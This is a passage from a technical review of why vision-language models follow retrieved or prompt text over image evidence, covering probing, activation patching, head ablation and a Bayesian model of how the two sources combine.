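Putting the question last raised LLaVA's score by 2.71 points but lowered Qwen's by 1.88, exactly back to its closed-book score. The order that helps one model can therefore cancel the benefit of retrieval for another. Repeating the question raised LLaVA's score by 4.19 points and barely changed Qwen's. Repetition accounts for most of LLaVA's gain from Zhao and colleagues' full method, which adds attention mixing and reaches 70.22%, but almost none of Qwen's.

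LLaVA may have improved because its question tokens could attend to the passage. But both changes also put a copy of the question right before the answer, where recency could help. Blocking the second copy from attending to the passage would distinguish the two explanations. If the gain remained, access to the passage would not be the cause.

Experiments on text-only models also support the causal-mask explanation. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) repeated the entire prompt so that every token in the second copy could attend to all of the first. Across seven models, accuracy improved significantly in 47 of 70 tests and never fell significantly. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were larger when the options came before the question, as we would expect if the causal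 mask had kept the model from using the question when it first processed the options.

Repetition made little difference when the models reasoned step by step, with five gains, one loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues suggest this is because such reasoning often starts by restating the question. They also cite a 2024 study by Shaier that found no gain from repeating only the question, so LLaVA's improvement may not be typical.

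According to *PARTREP* (2026), repeating the whole prompt doubles the memory needed to store its keys and values and quadruples the attention computation while the model reads it. In a VLM, repeating the retrieved text without the image would also leave the image competing with more text for attention. Repeating only a short question avoids most of the extra memory, computation and competition.

### More passages: length or distractors?

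Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that the right one is in the prompt, but it also adds distractors and length. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of passages for LLaVA-1.5-7B on InfoSeek, where the model's closed-book accuracy is 8.01%:

| Source of the passages | One passage | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 43.31 | 44.01 | 40.46 |
| CLIP retriever | 24.21 | 15.68 | 9.86 |

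With the real retriever, the model's score fell by 14.35 points when it received five passages instead of one. The top five passages include the top one, so missing evidence can't explain the decline. The model made much less use of the passage that had helped it when four others came with it.

Going from one oracle passage to five lowered the score by only 2.85 points. If the two sets of passages are about the same length, the remaining 11.5 points of the retriever's decline come from the content of its extra passages rather than their length. This division is rough because extra oracle passages may add useful information that offsets some of the harm from length, so 2.85 points could underestimate that harm. Order may also contribute. If the passages appear in ranked order, each new one moves the best match further from the answer and puts a worse match last.

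Cuconasu and colleagues separate the effect of the number of passages from the effect of distractor difficulty more cleanly. They kept the number of passages at five and replaced a weak distractor with a hard one, which lowered accuracy by about six points on average.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* found a larger effect in small text-only models. Each prompt contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete the code. At 2,048 tokens, surrounding the statement with similar ones about other nouns had almost no effect on the probability that Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right answer. A single statement giving the river a different code cut that probability to about a quarter of its value in a short prompt, and two such statements cut it to about a tenth. Some loss is unavoidable because nothing in the prompt indicates which code is correct,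 and guessing evenly between two codes would already halve the probability. A VLM with articles about several monasteries is in a better position, provided it can use the photograph to tell which article applies.

The same experiments measured the share of attention that went to the correct statement. Across five models, this share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, while prompt length explained 2% to 8%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. These results are correlational because the experiments did not change the attention directly.

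Length may still matter for questions that require reasoning. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* reports that, with prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could recite the relevant text exactly for 970 of 1,000 exam questions, yet its accuracy fell by 24.2% compared with short prompts. The extra text consisted of essays, which could also distract the model. When blank space replaced the essays, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school maths problems at 30,000 tokens, while Gemini gained 6.2.

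Blank space may not be neutral filler either. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% on exam questions without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. A prompt with five retrieved passages is usually much shorter than 30,000 tokens, so distractors are more likely than length to have caused the decline on InfoSeek.

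## Does reduced attention to the image cause the wrong answers?

Reduced attention to the image probably does not cause the wrong answers by itself. VLMs can attend to an image without using it in their answer, and the correct reading is often detectable inside a model that answers wrongly. Disabling a few attention heads that copy from the prompt can restore the correct answer. But most of this evidence comes from conflicts between an image and the model's memory. Most of the rest comes from single false statements, not retrieved documents.

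### Lost or outweighed

Suppose an X-ray shows clear lungs, but a retrieved report describes a lesion and the model wrongly reports one. The evidence from the X-ray may have been lost before it could affect the answer, and reduced attention to the image could easily cause such a loss. Or the evidence may have been outweighed, meaning that it raised the score of the right answer but the report raised the score of the wrong one more. In that case, the drop in attention may be only a side effect. There are also cases in between, where the evidence affects the answer but in a weakened form.

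When the image comes before the report in the prompt, the causal mask keeps the report from changing what the image tokens encode about the lungs. Any loss of that information must therefore happen when later tokens draw on the image tokens.

We can't tell from attention weights which explanation is right. A token with a high weight may contribute little to the output, as with attention sinks. The last token can also get image information indirectly, from question tokens that attended to the image in earlier layers. And the fall in attention to the image may be a result of the model's choice of source. Later layers may attend more to the report because early layers have already identified it as containing the answer.

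Researchers therefore use three other methods. The first is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states. For example, researchers record the state of one token at one layer for many photographs of fruit, then fit weights that predict each fruit's colour from that state. If the probe works on new photographs, the state contains colour information that a simple classifier can extract, though the model may not use it.

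Activation patching, which Paraselli and colleagues used on MLPs, tests use directly. In the usual version, which *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) sets out, researchers copy one component's activation from a run on a clean input into a run on a corrupted input, which leads to a different answer. In each run they measure the logit difference $LD$, the score of the clean answer minus the score of the corrupted one, before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. The share of the difference that the patch restores is

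$$R = \frac{LD_{patched} - LD_{corrupted}}{LD_{clean} - LD_{corrupted}}$$

If $LD$ is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching, the component restores half of the difference.

Head ablation removes an attention head's contribution by replacing its output with zero or with its average over many prompts. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) explains that patching tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while ablation tests whether it is necessary. The effect of ablating chosen heads must be compared with the effect of ablating random ones, because almost any damage to a model changes some answers.

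### Reading the image from a model that gets it wrong

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested ten VLMs on 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. The visible colour had a higher final score than the remembered one on 58% to 96% of the pictures, depending on the model. The researchers then asked whether the models encoded the colour less well when they failed.

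They first measured how far each model's states for the blue banana were from its states for an ordinary yellow one. The average distance for successes was 0.81 to 1.20 times the average for failures, and was significantly larger for successes only in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They also trained probes, which separated the classes well a tenth of the way through every model (AUC above 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and almost perfectly by the middle. The probes' confidence was nearly the same for successes and failures. This is good evidence that the models registered the change to the picture, but weaker evidence that they encoded "blue", because, as the researchers acknowledge, the probes might detect something correlated with the colour.

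Two of their other results show less than they seem to. Across the seven smaller models, the success rate correlated at 0.847 with the gap between the final scores of the two colours, but at only 0.198 with the strength of encoding. The first correlation is close to automatic, because a success is defined as a picture on which the visible colour has the higher final score. The second is based on only seven models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.65 to 0.83. The encoding distances also differ greatly in scale, averaging 3.8 in LLaVA-NeXT and 178.6 in Janus-Pro, so comparing them across models means little. Comparing successes and failures within each model is much more informative.

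The patching result has a similar problem. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues inserted states from the yellow-banana run into the blue-banana run. Replacing the states of all tokens at one layer flipped 60% to 84% of answers from the visible colour to the remembered one, while replacing only the last token's state flipped 0% to 1%. But replacing every token's state gives the later layers exactly what they would have received from a yellow banana, so we should expect "yellow" whichever layer they patch. This would also explain why no answer flipped from the remembered colour to the visible one.

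Replacing only the image tokens flipped 51% to 84% of answers, while replacing only the text tokens flipped at most 2%. The colour information was therefore still mostly in the image tokens at the layers tested.

In a harder task, more of the failures may come from perception. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested models on pairs of images, such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of 197 ordinary images but only 6 of the edited ones. When it wrongly gave the usual count, a reliable probe favoured the correct count at some intermediate layer in 49.8% of cases; for the 7B model, the figure was 62.5%. In the other cases, the models may never have encoded the count clearly.

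Zhou and colleagues also copied the last prompt token's state from the edited image's run into the ordinary image's run, one layer at a time. This had little effect until late in the model. At layer 27 of 36, the average shift towards the edited count jumped from 0.067 to 0.223 logits, almost entirely in that layer's attention step, and it reached 0.301 at the output. A patch at the output replaces everything the next token depends on, so 0.301 is the full average effect of the edit, and it multiplies the odds of the edited count against the usual one by only 1.35. The evidence reached the answer but was too weak by then to matter much, so this is one of the cases between loss and outweighing.

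### Readable information that the model doesn't use

Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, argue that a successful probe doesn't show that a model relies on the image. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another, then repeated the questions with a blank grey image. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Direction | Probe | Model, real image | Model, blank image |
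|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9 | 82.4 | 49.4 |
| Above or below | 94.1 | 58.5 | 59.6 |
| In front or behind | 77.2 | 31.4 | 45.1 |

The probe did best on "above or below", where replacing the image with a blank one made no difference to the model's accuracy. Amplifying the corresponding signal inside the model raised accuracy by 21 points with the real image and 19 points with the blank one, so most of the gain probably didn't come from hidden visual knowledge. For "in front or behind", the model used the image but tended to draw the opposite conclusion from it, so it was more accurate without the image.

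Liao and colleagues attribute the 94.1% to the model's habit of answering "above". But a fixed habit is the same for both kinds of question, so the probe must pick up something that varies with the right answer. That information could come from the image or from the names of the objects, since a lamp is usually above a floor. Probing the model's states when the image is blank would separate these possibilities. If the information did come from the image, then the model encodes visual evidence that it doesn't use.

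The objection also applies to the probes on blue bananas. They show that the model encoded information about the picture even when it failed, but not that this information affected the answer. To show that it was outweighed, we would need to see the score of "blue" fall when the image is replaced with a blank one, even in cases where the model answers "yellow".

### How the image's evidence reaches the answer

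*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) traced this route in eleven models with eight kinds of architecture. In one of the study's pictures, a pirate has an eagle on his shoulder, and the model has to complete a sentence whose answer from memory would be "parrot". The models' answers matched the image in 64% to 82% of such conflicts, depending on the model.

They ran each model on the original picture but replaced its states in one group of layers with states from a run on a greyscale copy, either at the image tokens or at the position where the answer begins. If this lowered the score of "eagle" relative to "parrot" as much as the greyscale picture itself did, the evidence must have been at that place in those layers. In every model, the evidence was at the image tokens in the early layers, and its influence had mostly moved to the answer position by the late layers. The switch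 came 53% to 74% of the way through the model.

Patching the last token probably had so little effect on answers about the blue bananas because it was done before the evidence reached that token. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues chose which layers to patch by finding where the visible colour first overtakes the remembered one, on average 42% of the way through LLaVA-1.5-7B. In Vankadaru and DuTell's test, the evidence reached that model's answer position at 58%. Lietzow and colleagues patched the last token in later layers of other VLMs and changed more than half of the answers.

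Vankadaru and DuTell next removed the 20 heads that add most to the score of the image's answer. In seven of the eight architectures, this switched 4% to 25% of the cases the image had won to the memorized answer, compared with at most 6.5% when random heads were removed. Tripling the strength of the heads' signals switched 12% to 33% of the cases memory had won to the image's answer. We would expect a higher figure if the image had usually lost narrowly at these heads, so either the image's signal there was weak, memory was far ahead, or much of the evidence passes through other parts of the model. On a second dataset, amplifying these heads worked better than amplifying random ones in only five of nine models.

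The method for choosing the 20 heads comes from *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin et al., 2025). In LLaVA-NeXT, the heads that favour the image's answer give about 60% of their attention to the image, compared with an average of 22% across all heads. A fall in average attention to the image could therefore come mostly from heads that have little effect on the answer, or it could hide a larger fall in the few heads that strongly affect it.

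Some models can also switch between answering from the image and answering from memory without moving their attention. Lietzow and colleagues showed five models a blue strawberry and asked either what colour "this strawberry" is or what colour a strawberry usually is. They found that 2.5% to 4.8% of the models' attention heads carry the remembered colour. Disabling these heads switched 68% to 96% of the remembered answers to the visible colour, but changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers that already gave the visible colour.

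In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, these heads gave the image about 19 to 24 percentage points less attention when the question asked for the usual colour. In PaliGemma, they gave it nearly the same attention for both questions but took different information from the tokens. So a model can stop following an image without a large drop in attention to it. The comparison isn't perfect, because "red" is the right answer to the second question, and the change of wording may affect the heads in ways unrelated to a conflict.

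### When text contradicts the image

*How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) paired photographs with false captions, such as a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked four models to report either the image or the caption. After the early layers, probes could recover both the real object and the captioned one. Another probe could classify, from the final layers, whether the image and caption agreed, with accuracy close to 100%. Most of the errors are therefore unlikely to come from a failure to encode the image, the caption or the conflict between them.

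In Qwen2.5-VL, Hua and colleagues found an attention head that promotes the image's answer, one that promotes the caption's, and a "router" head that promotes whichever source the question specifies. When the caption was false, the model correctly named the object in small photographs from CIFAR-10 only 34.5% of the time. Multiplying the image head's output by ten raised this to 47.5%. The same change to the router head raised it to 44.5%, and to the caption head lowered it to 24.8%. The heads evidently influence which source the model follows, but no single head controls it.

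*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found similar signals in three models that write out long chains of reasoning. Linear probes distinguished conflicts between image and text, image and memory, and memory and text, with AUCs of 93% to 99%. The signals were clearest in the middle to late layers. Tang's team labelled the conflicts from the models' written reasoning, so the probes may partly detect what a model is writing at that moment. In conflicts that involved an image, pushing a model towards the image worked better than pushing it away from it, which would be surprising if the model had already lost the image's information.

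The most direct test put a false number in the prompt. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Rudman and colleagues asked three models to count the objects in images and kept the images they counted correctly. They then asked each model to describe more objects than the image showed, for example four waterlilies when there were three. When the image had more than four objects, models answered as if the false number were correct up to 80% to 90% of the time.

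The researchers disabled one head at a time to see which ones made the models repeat the false number. They then disabled the top three together in Qwen2-VL and the top ten in each of the other two. These are the shares of answers with each number, in per cent:

| Answer | Heads disabled | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Janus-Pro-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False number | none | 42.58 | 56.51 | 64.10 |
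| False number | random | 37.80 | 54.60 | 58.30 |
| False number | chosen | 1.42 | 3.22 | 10.19 |
| True number | none | 45.68 | 37.70 | 30.54 |
| True number | random | 48.50 | 39.00 | 34.00 |
| True number | chosen | 77.80 | 70.66 | 70.90 |

Disabling the same heads also made the models less likely to accept a wrong colour given in the prompt. The share of answers that accepted the wrong colour fell from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro.

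The models could evidently still get the right number from the image once the prompt's influence was gone. This fits the explanation that the prompt outweighs the image information much better than the explanation that the information is lost. However, many of the chosen heads are in the first layer, including seven of the ten in LLaVA-OneVision. Disabling them may stop the model from processing the number in the prompt at all. The experiment would then be similar to deleting the number, and wouldn't show how the two sources affect the answer when the model has both.

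Disabling the heads also increased attention to the image. At the layer where attention changed most, it rose by 12 points in LLaVA-OneVision and by 4 to 5 points in the other two models. Attention could therefore be part of the explanation, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because true answers rose by 33 to 40 points in the two models where attention changed little.

*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) supports the idea that attention heads compete. Its experiments used questions with a false premise, such as one about an object that isn't in the image. Path patching, which isolates a head's effect along particular routes through the model, found heads in five models that make the answer more likely to follow the premise and others that make it less likely.

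Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, tested the attention explanation more directly. They took ten models that reason in writing before answering and began that reasoning with a false sentence about the image, such as one that gave the wrong colour for a cap. On photographs that the models otherwise answered correctly, the models gave the right answer only 49.8% of the time after the false sentence, compared with 94.3% after a neutral one. They were right only 47.5% of the time on questions that a model had answered with over 99% probability, so uncertainty about the image doesn't explain the errors.

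Models that accepted the false sentence still attended to the relevant object, but they almost never questioned the sentence in their reasoning. Increasing their attention to the image as they generated text did not solve the problem. Vankadaru and DuTell also found that steering attention made almost no difference to three LLaVA models on ordinary photographs that contradicted their default answers.

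When Lyu and colleagues replaced the photograph with a written description containing the same fact, average recovery rose to 86%. The models could correct the false sentence, but they did it much more often from text than from the photograph.

Attention can still affect the answer. In *InCue* (2026), a method that concentrates attention on the relevant part of the image corrected some wrong answers. In one case where it failed, it raised the correct option's score relative to the model's wrong choice by 2.09, which wasn't enough to overcome the wrong choice's initial lead.

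### What carries over to retrieved documents

The prompts in the tests of image against memory contain no documents that could draw attention away from the image. Models still ignored the image in many cases, so this kind of error can occur without added text. But these tests can't rule out that reduced attention to the image contributes to errors when a retriever does add text.

The image's evidence probably takes the same route when it conflicts with retrieved text as when it conflicts with the model's memory. Vankadaru and DuTell found that this evidence reached the answer position at about the same depth whether or not the image conflicted with memory. But memory is stored in the model's weights, while retrieved text has to come through attention, so the text can draw attention away from the image in the same heads. If a head's attention to the image falls from 60% to 30% and is spread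 over the image in the same way, the image's contribution to that head's output is halved.

In the ablations, removing the 20 chosen heads reversed at most about a quarter of the answers that had followed the image, so halving those heads' attention to the image should reverse fewer. The reductions in attention that Zhao and colleagues measured with retrieved text were all smaller than half. But retrieved text affects every head at once, and small losses in hundreds of heads could together have a larger effect than removing 20.

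The false number and the false opening sentence are closer to retrieval because they are text that conflicts with the image, but neither is a document. The number was part of the user's request, and the sentence was in the model's own reasoning. This difference in location clearly matters, because when Lyu and colleagues moved the false sentence into the user's prompt, some models followed it more and others less. Paraselli and colleagues did block attention to a retrieved passage, but their passages contradicted the model's memory rather than anything visible in the image.

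### An experiment that would settle it

Lietzow and colleagues suggest crossing two kinds of prompt with two kinds of image to isolate how a model resolves a conflict. The same design would work for retrieval. Take a photograph of a blue car and an edited copy in which the car is red. Pair each with a passage that says the car is red and with a passage of the same length that doesn't mention its colour. The image always comes first. In each case, measure the margin

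$$M = \log P(\text{blue}) - \log P(\text{red})$$

The effect of the image is the difference in $M$ between the blue photograph and the red one. These invented numbers show what each explanation predicts:

| Passage | $M$, blue car | $M$, red car | Effect of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour not mentioned | 4 | −4 | 8 |
| "Red", if the evidence is outweighed | −1 | −9 | 8 |
| "Red", if the evidence is mostly lost | −1 | −3 | 2 |

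The model wrongly answers "red" for the blue car in both of the last two rows. The image still moves the margin as much as before if the evidence is outweighed, but hardly moves it if the evidence is lost.

A smaller effect would not yet show that reduced attention is to blame. To test that, researchers could keep the passage that doesn't mention colour and lower the image's attention to the level they measured with the false one. *Beyond Modality Preference* describes a suitable technique, which adds an offset to the attention scores of one kind of token before the softmax. To change a head's attention on the image from $m$ to $m'$, the offset for every image token is

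$$\delta = \log\frac{m'(1-m)}{m(1-m')}$$

Lowering the image's total attention from 0.3 to 0.2, for example, takes an offset of about −0.54. Since every image token gets the same offset, their attention relative to each other stays the same and only the total changes. If the model still answers "blue", the fall in attention isn't enough to cause the error.

The reverse test removes the false passage's contribution but keeps the reduced attention to the image. Researchers would leave the passage in the input, hold all the attention weights fixed, and replace the passage's part of each head's output with its average over passages that don't mention colour. If "blue" returns, the passage's content caused the error. If the answer stays wrong, the reduced attention becomes a more likely cause. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) reports a related intervention that blocks attention from the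 question and answer tokens to the tokens containing the evidence. This sharply reduced a model's ability to retrieve both text and images, so it removes the evidence effectively. But blocking a passage this way also shifts its attention weight to the other tokens, including the image, so it would change both the passage's contribution and the attention to the image.

Edited cars are convenient because researchers know which answer each source supports. They should then run the same interventions on real retrieved documents that turned a correct answer wrong, and on an equal number that turned a wrong answer right. If restoring attention to the image undoes both kinds of change equally often, it is weakening the influence of retrieved text whether or not the text is misleading.

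## Does text win because models are biased or because it is stronger evidence?

In the most detailed test so far, the models followed the text over the image mainly because the text was stronger evidence, meaning that the text alone moved a model's answer further than the image alone did. Some of the models gave image evidence more weight and still followed the text on many questions. Strength in this sense doesn't show that the text should have had that influence, which depends largely on whether the retrieved passage is about what the picture shows.

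### More text than images in training

To support their suggestion that models favour text because they train on so much of it, Deng and colleagues give a theorem. It assumes a training set of $N$ text-only examples and $M$ multimodal examples, which combine an image with text. Training then finds the single set of parameters that gives the lowest average loss over all of them. If $L_{txt}$ and $L_{mul}$ are the expected losses on the two kinds of example, the average is

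$$L_{all} = \frac{N L_{txt} + M L_{mul}}{N + M}$$

Subtracting this from each loss shows how far each can be from the average:

$$L_{mul} - L_{all} = \frac{N}{N+M}\,(L_{mul} - L_{txt}), \qquad L_{txt} - L_{all} = \frac{M}{N+M}\,(L_{txt} - L_{mul})$$

If 95% of the examples are text-only, the average loss differs from the text loss by only 5% of the gap between the text and multimodal losses, and from the multimodal loss by 95% of that gap. A low average therefore guarantees a low loss on text-only examples, but the loss on multimodal examples can still be high.

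The theorem turns this into an upper bound on each loss. Both bounds include $\varepsilon_{cross}$, the largest gap between the two losses for any allowed parameters, multiplied by $N/(N+M)$ in the multimodal bound and $M/(N+M)$ in the text bound. The other terms in each bound are the lowest achievable loss on that kind of data and an error that shrinks as the training set grows. The proof also assumes that the examples are independent samples and that the model's weights and losses are bounded.

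This result doesn't show that models prefer text. A higher upper bound on the loss doesn't mean the loss itself is higher. Developers also usually train a language model on text first and add images later, so the model doesn't learn from one combined set. Most importantly, the theorem doesn't cover conflicts between image and text. A model with a high loss on multimodal examples might be misreading the images rather than reading them correctly and following the text anyway.

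The amount of text-only data can't be the whole explanation either. When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples, some with misleading text, its accuracy on photographs with false text rose from 28.69% to 71.25%. That few examples hardly change the overall ratio of text to images, so the kinds of examples a model learns from, and when, evidently matter too.

### Image keys and text keys

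A second explanation concerns the keys that attention compares with each query. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MaLoRA*, found that image and text tokens have very different keys, even though the same learned matrix produces both. They propose that queries match text keys better because the language model learned to form queries from text. Text tokens would then get higher attention scores whatever the image contained.

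They measured the separation with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is 0 when two sets of vectors have the same distribution. In the first layer of three models, the MMD between image keys and text keys was 0.57 to 0.95, compared with at most 0.09 between two samples of the same kind of key. The exact size of the gap is less certain, because another set of early-layer measurements in the paper gives about 0.5 for LLaVA-1.5-7B instead of about 0.95.

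This separation doesn't show that text gets higher scores. Suppose a query is (1, 0), the text keys cluster around (1, 2) and the image keys cluster around (1, −2). The clusters are far apart, but a key at the centre of either one scores 1. Testing the explanation would require comparing both kinds of key with the model's actual queries.

Zheng and colleagues also tried to close the gap by fine-tuning. Their method learns separate updates for image keys and text keys, and penalizes the distance between the two sets of keys. A small gate network sets how much of each update a token receives. Fine-tuning reduced the early-layer MMD by 0.03 to 0.18, and attention from text tokens to the image increased in most layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The method was at least as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning on the benchmarks they tested.

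It's unclear how much of that improvement came from bringing the keys together. On WeMath, a set of maths problems with figures, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 68.10% after ordinary fine-tuning, 68.16% with only the distance penalty added, 69.88% with only the gate's training signal added, and 70.75% with the full method. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the penalty alone produced most of the gain, from 35.00% to 36.67%, but so did the gate signal alone. These benchmarks also mostly test general accuracy, so a higher score doesn't show that the model resists misleading text.

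### Attention per token

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, measured how much attention models give each text token compared with each image token. If $A_T$ is the total attention on the text tokens, $|T|$ their number, and $A_O$ and $|O|$ the same quantities for the image or other non-text input, their Modality Dominance Index is

$$MDI = \frac{A_T / |T|}{A_O / |O|}$$

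An MDI above 1 ("text dominance") means that the average text token gets more attention than the average image token, not that text gets most of the attention. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a benchmark of exam questions with images, the MDI rose from 2.26 in the first two layers to 33.10 in the last two. The image still received 54.4% of the attention in those last layers, because it had 3,584 tokens and the text only about 119.

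The index is particularly unsuitable for retrieval. Suppose a prompt has 576 image tokens and 50 text tokens, and each group gets half of the attention. The MDI is then 11.5. If adding 500 tokens of retrieved text reduces the image's share to 30%, the MDI falls to 2.4, which indicates that text has become less dominant even though the image has lost two-fifths of its attention.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the imbalance arises because an image produces many tokens with overlapping information, and attention spreads thinly among them. To test this, they repeated the non-text tokens five or ten times without changing the text. In the last layers, ten copies raised the MDI from 1.16 to 8.70 for an audio model, from 3.52 to 16.25 for a time-series model, and from 0.20 to 1.35 for a model that processes graphs (networks of linked items).

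Within a single attention head, though, copying image tokens without changing their scores would leave the MDI the same. The index can rise because Wu and colleagues average attention over heads first, which can also distort sharpness. For example, suppose there are 100 text tokens and 100 image tokens, and one head gives text 90% of its attention while another gives it 10%. The MDI after averaging is 1. If each image token instead appears ten times with the same score, the MDI rises to 3.2, while the image's share of attention rises from 50% to 76%.

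Something similar seems to have happened in the graph model. Its published indices imply that text's total share fell from 86% to roughly 80% when the researchers repeated the graph tokens ten times, even though the MDI rose above 1. The test shows that token count affects the index, but not that the models came to rely more on text.

Another test shows that the MDI is a poor guide to accuracy. Wu and colleagues removed 90% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens. When they kept the tokens that received the most attention in the vision encoder, the MDI fell from 15.63 to 3.46, but accuracy barely changed, from 33.23% to 33.70%. When they dropped tokens at random, the MDI was almost the same, at 3.49, but accuracy fell to 30.29%. Accuracy depended more on which parts of the image remained than on the balance of attention per token.

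They also sorted questions by MDI and removed the images. In the highest-MDI group, accuracy fell from 30% to 10%, which they take as evidence that the model neglects images when it needs them most. But the fall also shows that the model had been using those images despite the high MDI. The reported group accuracies are multiples of 5%, which suggests as few as 20 questions in each group, so the differences may be partly chance.

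These explanations all leave out how clearly each source supports its answer. If a photograph is blurry and a sentence names the colour, a model could follow the sentence without having any general preference for text.

### Combining two sources with Bayes' rule

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) separates the strength of the evidence from the weight a model gives it. The method comes from research on human perception, where scientists blur or distort what participants see to learn how people combine sight with touch or hearing.

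Suppose a text $t$ supports the answer $a_T$ and an image $v$ supports a different answer, $a_V$. The model's preference is the logarithm of the odds between them:

$$s = \log\frac{P(a_T \mid t, v)}{P(a_V \mid t, v)}$$

A positive $s$ favours the text's answer, a negative one the image's. A value of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1 for the text's answer. The question is also in the prompt, but the formulas leave it out for brevity. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer is proportional to how probable the evidence would be if that answer were true, multiplied by how probable the answer was beforehand:

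$$s = \log\frac{P(t, v \mid a_T)}{P(t, v \mid a_V)} + \pi_0, \qquad \pi_0 = \log\frac{P(a_T)}{P(a_V)}$$

The prior $\pi_0$ is the model's preference when it sees only the question.

Barua and colleagues then assume that the text and the image are independent evidence once the answer is fixed. If the sky is blue, for example, the chance of a particular caption doesn't depend on the particular photograph. Then $P(t, v \mid a) = P(t \mid a)\,P(v \mid a)$, and the logarithm of the product becomes a sum:

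$$s = e_T + e_V + \pi_0, \qquad e_T = \log\frac{P(t \mid a_T)}{P(t \mid a_V)}, \qquad e_V = \log\frac{P(v \mid a_T)}{P(v \mid a_V)}$$

Here $e_T$ is the evidence from the text and $e_V$ is the evidence from the image. The researchers can't observe either directly, but they can ask the model the question with only the text. By the same reasoning, the model's preference is then $s_T = e_T + \pi_0$, so subtracting the prior $\pi_0$ gives $e_T$. They get $e_V$ in the same way from an image-only prompt.

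Their second assumption is that a model may give too much or too little weight to each source, by amounts that stay the same from question to question:

$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

If both weights are 1, each source has the same effect when combined with the other as it has alone. The model is biased towards text if the ratio $\beta_T/\beta_V$ is above 1 and towards the image if it is below 1.

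Text can win against a bias towards the image. Take $\beta_T = 0.6$, $\beta_V = 1$, $e_T = 3$, $e_V = -1.5$ and no prior. Then

$$s = 0.6 \times 3 + 1 \times (-1.5) = 0.3$$

and the model gives the text's answer a probability of 57% against the image's. With equal weights of 1, that would have been 82%. The bias towards the image helped, but not enough. If the text's evidence fell below 2.5, the image would win with the same weights.

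### How well the rule predicts answers

The dataset has 2,765 conflicts: 1,000 about scanned documents, 1,000 about everyday photographs and 765 about real-world scenes such as streets. For the documents and photographs, Barua and colleagues used the false texts that Deng's team had written. For the scenes, a language model wrote a one- or two-sentence passage and often had to rewrite the question too.

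They tested four open models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash. They blurred each image to six levels and, separately, replaced between 0% and 100% of the words in each text with random ones. Combining these gave 36 versions of every conflict. More blur moved the models towards the text's answer, and more random words moved them towards the image's.

To fit the two weights, the researchers used only versions in which at least one source was intact. They then predicted the answers to new questions in which both sources were damaged. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in $s$ that each rule explains, averaged over the three kinds of image:

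| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow whichever source gives the clearer preference | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add the evidence, both weights 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Add the evidence, two fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| The same, plus an interaction term | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Fitted weights for both sources and the prior, plus a constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

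The first rule does worst, so the models combine both sources rather than simply picking the one they are more certain about. Fitting the weights helps a lot, which means the models do have biases. More complicated rules and a random forest, which can fit curves and many kinds of interactions, add almost nothing.

The interaction term, $\beta_I e_T e_V$, lets the image's weight depend on the strength of the text evidence. If clear text made these models ignore the image, adding this term should have improved the predictions. It did not, which is some evidence that text outweighs the image rather than displacing it.

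The image's weight, $\beta_V$, also suggests that text wins because it is stronger evidence. When the researchers fitted the rule to individual questions, $\beta_V$ was between 0.59 and 0.93, which would mean the image lost some of its influence when the text was present. But errors in measuring $e_V$ tend to make this weight look too small. Averaging over all the questions at each level of damage before fitting reduces such errors, and $\beta_V$ was then between 0.84 and about 1.16. On average, the image kept most or all of its influence, as we would expect if the text outweighed it. However, these texts are short, and five retrieved reports could draw much more attention away from the image.

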